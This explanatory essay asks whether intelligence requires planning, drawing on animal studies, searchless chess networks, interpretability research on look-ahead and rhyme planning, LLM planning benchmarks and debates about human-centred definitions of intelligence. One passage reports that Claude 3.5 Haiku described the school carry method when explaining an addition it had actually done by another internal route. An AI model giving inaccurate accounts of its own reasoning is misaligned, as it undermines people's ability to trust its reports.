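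*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review of research on birds, reports that the debate about ravens continues, but argues that associative learning can't explain everything birds do. For example, chicks with no relevant experience will walk away from something they want to get around a barrier. This is good evidence that the chicks did not have to learn this ability, though an inborn ability need not involve planning either.

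Lind claims only that associative learning could explain the two studies, and the simulations support that. They don't show that ravens actually work this way. A better test would offer the animals a new tool that has never led to a reward but would obviously work. Lind's learner would have no reason to choose it, whereas a planner might see what it was for. The simulations also don't establish the second premise, because they show a non-planning system doing only about as well as the animals.

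### Luck, and how people judge intelligence

Someone who wins the lottery gets richer than most people who plan their finances, but few people would say this makes her more intelligent. The three-step argument is consistent with this, because it defines intelligence as effectiveness across a range of conditions, and buying a lottery ticket almost always fails to make someone rich. *Outcome or Strategy?* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) investigated whether people allow for luck in this way when they judge others.

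In one study, people watched short animations of a mouse searching a maze for a treat and rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. The treat was equally likely to be in any square the mouse had not yet seen. Some mice searched in the most efficient order, and either found the treat early or had to search almost everywhere. Others followed a hunch that happened to be right. In the first experiment, 12 people gave efficient mice 4.7 when lucky and 4.6 when unlucky, but gave mice with lucky hunches only 3.9.

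The second experiment, with 30 people recruited online, included films that stopped before the mouse found the treat. This time people fell into two groups.

| What the mouse did | 19 people who judged by strategy | 11 people who judged by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Searched efficiently and was lucky | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Searched efficiently and was unlucky | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Followed a lucky hunch | 4.0 | 4.9 |
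| Made a good choice before the film stopped | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Made a poor choice before the film stopped | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Wandered inefficiently | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Kryven (2018), in *Attributed Intelligence*, later had 94 people search mazes before rating other people's searches. Those who planned less well were more likely to judge by outcome. *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) reported that people consider both the plan and the outcome. How much weight they give to each is related to how well they do at cognitive reflection, roughly the ability to question one's first answer. People seem to rely on outcomes when they lack the information or the mental capacity to judge the plan.

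Most people care about how the mouse searches, but they may still agree with Ana rather than Ben. Kryven describes efficiency as the *expected* outcome, meaning how well a way of searching would do on average. A person who gives an efficient but unlucky mouse 4.5 may therefore be judging its capability rather than its performance in one maze, as Ana would. The experiments did not include a mouse that followed a fixed rule and searched just as efficiently. Such a mouse would have looked exactly like a planner, so people would presumably have given it the same marks.

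Researchers have to show people a system's mechanism to find out whether they care about it. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, taught people a simple programming language, then showed them pairs of maze-solving programs and asked which was better. In some pairs, both programs behaved identically in the maze shown, but one could have solved many more mazes. About 62% chose that program. Ana would have chosen it too, because the code shows that it can do more.

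Another result is better evidence for Ben. When two programs performed equally well, 89% of people in the first experiment and 66% in the second preferred the one with shorter code. Perceived capability does not explain this preference, because when Bigelow and Ullman asked another group which program would solve more mazes, slightly more than half chose the longer one. People were therefore judging something about the program besides what it could do, although "better" may not mean "more intelligent".

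### Narrow ranges and borrowed goals

The evolved antenna beat a human design, but the program that produced it can only design antennas. The people who made the conventional antenna can also cook, drive and raise children. Over the whole range of things that people do, the program is hardly effective at all. The second premise is therefore harder to satisfy over a wide range, at least if the planner is competent, because a wide range includes many new situations, where planning helps most. But it also includes emergencies that leave no time to plan and situations in which the planner's model is wrong, so the planner isn't guaranteed to be more effective. Natural selection and human engineers can each produce things that the other can't, so which is more effective overall depends on how much weight each kind of design gets.

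A different worry is that natural selection has no goals to be effective at. If we may choose a goal after seeing the result, even a boulder is effective at getting to the bottom of a hill. We can avoid this by fixing the goal in advance and changing the obstacles. The boulder then fails because it stops at the first wall. The antenna program did well when the engineers changed its task, and natural selection can serve chosen goals too. Breeders who decide which animals reproduce have used inherited variation to get heavier sheep and faster horses, although the breeders may be doing some planning.

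The goals in these examples belong to people, but a system could arguably be intelligent without goals of its own. One reader of Overcoming Bias imagined a machine that works out what its user wants and tells her the best way to get it. The reader would call this machine intelligent even though it pursues nothing for itself. Legg and Hutter's definition also allows this, since they give their agents a reward to collect and don't ask whether the agents chose it. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes choosing sensible goals would need to add that requirement to the first premise.

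### When someone else did the planning

A non-planning system may be effective only because someone or something else planned for it. The look-up table that stores AIXI's first moves scores almost as well as AIXI, but AIXI did all the planning that produced those moves. The antenna program's success likewise depended on engineers who knew what to ask for. Ben could say that in such cases the intelligence is the planner's and the system only uses the results.

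Under the first premise, it doesn't matter where an ability came from. A doctor who learned every treatment from a textbook is still a capable doctor. It is still useful to know whether a system relies on someone else's plans, because stored plans cover only the situations that the planner foresaw. If the system also copes with situations that nobody foresaw, its designer's planning can't fully explain its ability. This is true of the antenna program to a small degree, since the engineers didn't know what shape it would find. Neural networks that learned to play chess by imitating a program that searches are a harder case, because they can play well in new positions but learned how from a planner.

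Natural selection does not plan, but it produced the human brain, including its ability to plan. If Ben insists that credit for an ability belongs to whatever produced it, he must also credit natural selection with every human plan.

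## Chess programs and language models that act without a search step

The chess programs that Ben calls calculators all search. Researchers have built neural networks that play well without searching. Such a network takes in a position, runs a fixed series of calculations once, and outputs a move. If these networks don't plan, they support the second premise of the three-step argument, that some non-planning system is more effective than some planning system.

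### Chess without search

A searching program such as Stockfish tries out sequences of moves and replies on an internal board. It estimates how good the resulting positions are, then works back to pick its first move, assuming both players will play well. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses a neural network to identify promising moves and evaluate positions, and it searches mostly the lines the network rates highly. Both programs plan, because they compare the positions they predict different moves will lead to.

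In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each of the 15.3 billion estimates, which adds up to about 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the highest-scoring one.

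In fast games against people on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs on the site was 2299. They suggest the gap arises because people resign lost positions while programs play on, and because programs exploit the network's occasional mistakes more effectively. People and programs also seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings run well above in-person ratings for players of equal strength, and because nobody had tested these networks in slow games.

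Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs.

| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds for each position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |

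Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% in their games. The stronger version of Stockfish should therefore score about 97% against DeepMind's network. The two rows for Leela show much the same system with and without planning, a comparison missing from the three-step argument. Search adds 566 rating points, so Leela should score about 96% against its own network without search.

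The strongest chess programs still search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a new network design that added over 100 points to Leela's rating and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments, but Leela used search in those games.

DeepMind's network also had an odd weakness in positions it had nearly won. If several moves lead to a certain win, they all score close to 100%, so the scores give no basis for choosing checkmate in three moves over checkmate in five. The network may switch between winning plans from one turn to the next and eventually fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them scored above 99%. The network therefore achieved its rating with a little help from a program that searches.

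### Stockfish's planning

The word "amortized" in the DeepMind paper's title comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over time. Stockfish did an enormous amount of planning before the network played its first game. The network benefits from that planning on every move, so Ben could again give the credit to Stockfish.

He would be right about where the network's ability came from. According to Miłosz and colleagues, researchers trained every network of this kind to imitate a stronger but slower teacher. But the network can't be looking up stored results, because only 1.33% of the test puzzles began from a position in its training data. It must have learned some general way of estimating the result of a search. Similarly, a shopkeeper who has weighed thousands of bags of apples can guess the weight of a new bag by lifting it, even though she has never seen that bag on the scales.

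Miłosz and colleagues took a network that had learned from Leela's searches and trained it further by having it play against itself. It used no search in this further training or in play. After about 2,000 rounds of adjustment, it solved 94.9% of a large set of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly better. The network could therefore learn a little more without further help from search. Because it was already strong, the experiment doesn't show that it could have become strong without any such help.

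### Looking ahead inside the network

Engineers can leave the search step out of a program without knowing what its network has learned to do. Leela's network has 15 layers, each working on the results of the one before, so it could calculate in several steps, some of which might involve future moves.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the chess program Leela's neural network looks ahead when the program's search is switched off. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker one did not, since easy positions may not require looking ahead. Each solution began with a move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move. The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates it at every layer. The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that reads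 one piece of information from these numbers, to predict where the follow-up move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random settings.

This is only a correlation, since the network might contain information about the winning moves without using it to choose a move. To test whether it does, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that changed how good the winning move was. They ran the network on both versions and copied its internal numbers for one square from the changed version into the original. Copying the numbers for the square where the follow-up move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the one they had changed and the one where the first move lands,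 would have cut it only to about 37%.

They also found a connection that carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, switching off this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

These experiments are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves. But planning also involves comparing different futures, and Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Interfering with the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, as expected if it were comparing the two. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions this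 interpretation, using as its standard what chess players call calculation, the ability to make moves in one's head and evaluate the resulting position.

Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the network finally played a different one. The network showed much the same signs of look-ahead in these puzzles as in the ones it solved. But the right move was usually a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

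### A network that learned to plan from rewards

Leela's network learned from the results of searches, which may explain why it picked up something like search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that was not trained on search results. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck in a corner, so it helps to think ahead. The network is model-free, meaning that it learned from rewards without a built-in model of what its actions would lead to.

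Bush and colleagues require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to read, for each square of the maze, whether the network would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together the probes' outputs formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for five turns before starting, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately. In some mazes the network first formed an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are less conclusive than the evidence that it has plans.

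To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built mazes with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They changed its internal numbers so that the squares on the short route were marked as never to be used and the start of the long route was marked as the way to go. The network then took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%, depending on which layer they changed. Changes of similar size in random directions had the same effect in only 28% to 34% of trials for the network's own route and 4% to 32% for the box's route.

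This network plans, even though it is called "model-free". The name describes how its designers built it.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model writes one word at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of activity that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" had appeared inside the model at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line.

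When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It usually also changed the earlier words to lead up to the new ending.

This is planning in an everyday sense, but it is less clearly a comparison of possible futures than the Sokoban network's choice of routes. The model had two candidate words, and nobody showed that it predicted how each line would turn out before choosing one. Lindsey and colleagues also found words chosen in advance in only about half the poems they studied. The model may have written the others without planning ahead, or their tools may have failed to detect the plan.

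Other language models can rhyme without doing this. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of many sizes from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, because they didn't use the information at the line break. They used the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyming word.

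Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to predict a model's later outputs from its internal state does not prove that it plans. If a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its later outputs, but printing even numbers takes no planning. They count a model as planning only if an internal pattern causes both the later word and the words that prepare for it. In their clearest case, a model has to finish a sentence about someone who handles financial records, and the word "accountant" is active inside it early enough to make it write "an" instead of "a". The same family of models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming verse.

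### Planning problems for language models

Several early studies concluded that language models cannot plan. They usually gave a model a puzzle, such as rearranging a stack of blocks, and checked whether the steps it listed would solve it. Most of the models' answers failed, and critics said that the models were only matching patterns in text.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp repeated the comparison with newer models and much harder puzzles. They tested the models against classical planners, programs that receive a formal description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For example, the description might say that a truck in Paris is carrying a package that has to get to London. The test had 45 new tasks in each of eight areas, and a separate program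 checked every plan. In a second version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it removes the clues a language model could get from a word like "truck".

| System | Type | Solved, out of 360 | Solved with names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
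| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |

LAMA is the planner that earlier studies used for comparison, and Scorpion Maidu won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition. GPT-5 matched LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, beat both planners. The block-stacking tasks in this test had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a common older test. Gemini recognized four of the eight puzzles even with the names replaced, so it may have drawn on examples from its training. But in the four it didn't recognize, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names.

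The classical planners are still far cheaper to run because they usually solve a task within seconds on a single processor, while the language models need large clusters of specialized chips. The planners also have a clear advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan and not just one that works.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, if planning means producing plans that work. They don't show how the models produce those plans. In the block puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works, and someone who knows it can follow it without comparing different sequences of moves.

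### Reasoning in writing

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Corrêa and colleagues think this training probably explains most of the jump from GPT-4.1's 20 tasks to GPT-5's 205, though those two models also differ in other ways.

Writing before answering helps because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word. A model that has to answer immediately must fit any planning into the layers it runs through before the first word. Writing first lets it note down a possible action, work out what would follow, reject it and try another, and read all of this when it produces the next word. Gemini wrote much more when the names were random strings, and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 words and word fragments.

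*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) calls it internal planning when a model develops a plan in its own text. In external planning, a separate search program uses the model to explore possible moves. Both involve representing different futures and comparing them. A model is planning if it writes "If I move the red block first, the blue one will be stuck, so I'll start with the blue one" and then starts with the blue one for that reason.

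The words "for that reason" matter because what a model writes need not match how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of steps estimated the total while another worked out that it must end in 5. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after answering, but reasoning written beforehand could also have little effect on the answer. One could test this in much the same way as the Sokoban network's routes, by changing a step in the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

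A language model picks each word without a search step, however much it writes, but the text is also part of how the system reaches its answer. A woman who can't multiply two large numbers in her head may do it easily on paper, and she is still multiplying. Similarly, a model that can't compare two plans before writing its first word may be able to compare them on the page. Anyone who calls it a non-planning system needs to specify whether they mean the model when it answers immediately or when it has room to write.

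### Finding a non-planning system that wins

At first sight, chess supplies many examples for the second premise. DeepMind's network beats most of its human opponents on Lichess, and people plan their moves. It should also beat language models that compare moves in writing, since *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that apparently none had reached competition standard this way by April 2026.

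These are examples of a non-planning system winning only if DeepMind's network doesn't plan, and the lack of a built-in search step doesn't establish that. Jenner and colleagues also switched off Leela's search and still found look-ahead. They note that DeepMind's network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too. Its rating would be 2895 whether or not it plans. To argue that the network isn't intelligent because it doesn't plan, Ben would also need evidence beyond the missing search step.

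Showing that a network doesn't plan is harder than showing that it does, because a probe that finds nothing may have been designed to detect the wrong thing. Ma and Rui have better evidence than a failed probe, since they found the information about the rhyme and showed that changing it made almost no difference. But they tested particular places in one kind of poem, and the same models may plan when they write something else. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position. It may do so in a difficult puzzle and rely on simpler cues when the right move is obvious.

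Someone defending the second premise therefore has to name a task and show that the system doesn't compare futures while doing it. One could disable the connections in Leela's network that carry information back from future moves, then let it play. If it still beat people who plan, it would be a better example than the intact network, which may win by looking ahead.

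## Is the human way of thinking better in itself?

Deep Blue planned its moves, so Garry Kasparov could not complain that it had beaten him without planning. He complained about how it planned. Kasparov, in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, says that Deep Blue "was only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", and adds that losing to a $10 million alarm clock did not make him feel any better. It evaluated 200 million possible moves a second and won, as Kasparov puts it, by number-crunching. Ben would agree with every word. But someone who ranks human thinking above Deep Blue's could be making any of three claims:

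1. People are now more capable than machines at some tasks.
2. The human mechanism tends to produce more capability than other mechanisms do.
3. The human mechanism is superior whatever it produces.

Researchers can test whether people are more capable than machines at a task by giving it to both and comparing the results. The answer can change, as it did for chess in the 1990s. Researchers can also test whether the human mechanism tends to produce more capability, but this takes more work because they would have to compare many systems, some that work like people and some that don't, and give them all the same tasks, time and training.

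No result could count against the claim that the human mechanism is superior whatever it produces. If a machine with a completely different mechanism did everything as well as people, after the same amount of experience, someone who holds this view would still rank the machine lower. They may be making a value judgement. Some people prefer a hand-carved table to an identical one from a factory because they value the carver's skill, and someone could value human understanding for its own sake in the same way. They can give reasons for this preference, but it doesn't show that the human mechanism works better.

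Or they may be relying on a definition. If "intelligent" means "thinking as people do", a machine that thinks differently is by definition not intelligent, whatever it can do. People can define the word this way, though it may be unwise, but it is misleading to present the result as a discovery about machines.

Kasparov's remark is ambiguous. He may have meant that Deep Blue could only play chess, as an alarm clock can only ring, which is a correct claim about what it could do. Or he may have meant that number-crunching isn't real intelligence however well it works, which no game of chess could disprove.

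### Machines modelled on human knowledge

AI researchers have often tried to build human ways of thinking into their programs, and the results are evidence on whether those ways make a system more capable. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of these attempts. He finds that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computing overtakes this approach.

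One of his examples is chess, where most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue succeeded with brute-force search. They said that such search was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much less of this knowledge and much more computation.

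The chess researchers complained that search was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess like Deep Blue. The first complaint was about capability, and search combined with learning later succeeded in Go. The second was true, but it didn't affect who would win.

Sutton's evidence is weaker against the human mechanism itself. He warns against building in "how we think we think", and people may be wrong about how they think. A grandmaster often can't say where a good move came from. The programs that lost implemented a theory about human thought, so their failure doesn't show that what brains actually do is inferior. Sutton also says he wants AI agents that can discover things as people can. His lesson depends on computing getting steadily cheaper, which makes it less useful to an engineer with a fixed budget and a deadline next month.

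### Two biases against machines

Anthropocentric bias is judging other systems by human ways of doing things without showing that those ways matter. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of it.

Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test was meant to measure. A child who fails a false-belief test because its wording is confusing can be misjudged in the same way. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The keys that the man near the doors is holding are rusty." But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences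 more complicated than any the people had seen.

A dispute about letter puzzles is harder to settle. In one such puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person at new puzzles of this kind. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models' scores fell. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which these models did badly without a program to help them. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the lower scores.

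Researchers can test this reply, so it can't be used to excuse every failure. They can give a model a counting tool and see whether it then solves the puzzles. If it does, the model's weakness is in counting and not in analogy. The model would still not suit someone who needs a system to solve shuffled puzzles without help.

The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a machine's success because the machine did not use a human method. Someone with this bias assumes that a model's strategy can't be general if it differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a language model that has learned a general method of addition, though not the one people use. They say such a model is competent at addition, unlike one that has only a look-up table of sums.

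### How language models add

Researchers soon found models much like the imaginary one. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized language models add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models arrange numbers in a helix, like steps on a spiral staircase. The height of a step gives the number's rough size. The staircase goes round once every ten steps, so 7, 17 and 27 are directly above one another. The full pattern combines four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

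The model adds by rotating these circles, like moving the hand of a clock. Take 7 + 9. On the circle of ten, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 9 is nine tenths. Together they make one full turn and six tenths, so the answer ends in 6. On the circle of a hundred, they make sixteen hundredths of a turn, which gives 16. But 16 and 17 are very close together on the circle of a hundred, and Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that the smaller circles help to tell such neighbours apart.

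One of the three models, GPT-J, depends heavily on the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark erased the helix from the model's internal numbers, they did about as much damage as when they erased everything stored in the same place.

The method also works on things other than sums. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, found that another of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, uses its addition circuitry for days and months too. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers altered the sum inside the model, it named a different month. To do this, they had to push the internal values far above their normal range, and they accept that their account is incomplete.

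Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition when it had used a different one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of calculating internally.

Plenty of adults would work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and nobody thinks they have failed to add. So the fact that none of these models carries the 1 doesn't show that none of them really adds, though Ben might say it does. Levesque's test, whether there is a general procedure that takes the numbers apart and puts the results together, seems better. The rotating circles pass it, at least for numbers of this size.

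### Favouring no species in advance

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo wants to keep human bias out of the definition of intelligence. On this view, a good notion of intelligence should not favour in advance one species over another, living things over machines, or one kind of internal mechanism over another. The reason is practical, since psychologists, AI researchers and people who study animals can't share a concept that makes humans the standard for everything else.

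Coelho Mollo therefore describes intelligence by behaviour alone. An intelligent system acts appropriately often enough, in a variety of circumstances and for the goals it plausibly has. It also adapts its behaviour appropriately to changes in circumstances and to its past experience.

Ben could agree that a definition of intelligence shouldn't favour any species and still insist that intelligence requires planning. A definition that requires comparing predicted futures doesn't mention people, and researchers would have to find out which animals and machines meet it. It breaks only the rule against favouring a mechanism. Coelho Mollo admits that this rule might not last, because research could show that intelligence requires one particular kind of organization. People may also turn out to be the most intelligent species under a neutral definition, but researchers would have to establish this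 rather than assume it.

Scientists who study animals have ranked the mechanisms behind behaviour as higher or lower for more than a century. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn and knew that Tony first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

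The canon is a useful warning against reading too much into clever behaviour, and in that spirit Lind showed that a simple learner could do what the ravens did. But the canon assumes a scale with human reasoning at the top. It is also a rule about which explanation to try first, and doesn't establish how much a "low" mechanism can achieve. Halina's ducklings, for example, learned an abstract relation by imprinting. Calling them unintelligent because imprinting is low on the scale would treat a rule about evidence as a ranking of worth.

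People rarely apply the canon to each other, although much of what they do is habit. Millière and Rathkopf cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means defining mental terms by the human case while exaggerating how well humans think. They also warn against correcting one bias with its opposite, and quote the philosopher Elliott Sober: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

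### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". By "familiar" they mean only "like us". A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and an octopus is more familiar than a chatbot because the octopus, like us, has to find food and a mate.

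They expect AI to remain better than any person at some tasks and worse than most people at others. Its mistakes can look ridiculous. For example, researchers can alter a photograph in ways that people can't see and make an image-recognition program give it an obviously wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people don't notice. This finding counts against the view of critics who have taken such mistakes as proof that these programs understand nothing.

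Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards, and they still look unequal after we measure them. A creature immune to the illusion might find our mistake absurd. We don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence, so a single absurd mistake shouldn't prove that a machine lacks it.

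The comparison is fair within limits, but it would not apply to a system that made many absurd mistakes on many kinds of task. Strange mistakes can also be more dangerous than familiar ones. Road designers know roughly what tired drivers overlook, but they have had much less time to learn how a camera and a neural network fail in unfamiliar conditions.

If a system works very differently from a human mind, that is equally a reason to distrust its good results. People who do well on IQ tests are often good at other kinds of thinking too. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but the link between test scores and other abilities was found in people and may not hold for machines.

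### What can be said for the human way

People learn a great deal from a few examples. A child who has seen one giraffe in a picture book can recognize a real one at the zoo, whereas language models need enormous amounts of training text. This favours people on Chollet's definition, which considers how much experience a system needed to learn a skill.

The comparison depends on what counts as experience. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the biggest language model has from text. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* puts the child's time awake at about 16,000 hours. The child may need to see only one giraffe because she has already seen so many other things. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

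Brains also use little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single powerful AI chip can draw 700. Speed can make up for this. In an hour the brain uses 20 watt-hours, and in a minute the chip uses about 12, so the chip would use less energy if it could do an hour's human work in a minute. (This ignores the energy it takes to train a model or bring up a person.)

The human brain learns from few examples and uses little power, which are good reasons for engineers to study it. They also support the claim that the human mechanism tends to produce more capability, at least when examples or power are scarce. But anyone who prefers the human mechanism for these reasons would have to change their mind if another mechanism learned from fewer examples on less power.

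Another argument for using humans as the standard is based on the meaning of the word "intelligence". People learned to talk about intelligence by talking about each other, and humans are still the only undisputed example of a creature that thinks with language, so it may seem that anything else must be measured against them. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for first, but should not require every intelligent system to have them.

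Suppose a child learns the word "dog" from the family poodle. She would be wrong to insist that a greyhound isn't a dog because its coat isn't curly, but right not to call a cat a dog. Other dogs must resemble the poodle in some way, but she can't learn which way from the poodle alone. Similarly, we can't learn from humans alone which of their features something must share to be intelligent. Making living brain cells part of the definition would rule out intelligent computers by logic alone, leaving nothing to investigate.

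### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Human thinking would deserve special status if it were uniquely general. LeCun argued on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

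The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the opposing views of LeCun and Hassabis. LeCun used chess as an example, which he thinks people play badly because they can't remember enough possible lines of play. Hassabis found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

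Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They also find the usual view circular, since it defines generality by what humans can do and then holds up humans as the model of generality.

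*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes an earlier argument by LeCun that begins with the million or so nerve fibres leaving each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the fibres can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those patterns into two groups, such as "cat" and "not cat". No brain or computer could learn more than a minute fraction of these ways of sorting. Nearly all of them are arbitrary, so it is hard to see why anyone would want to learn them.

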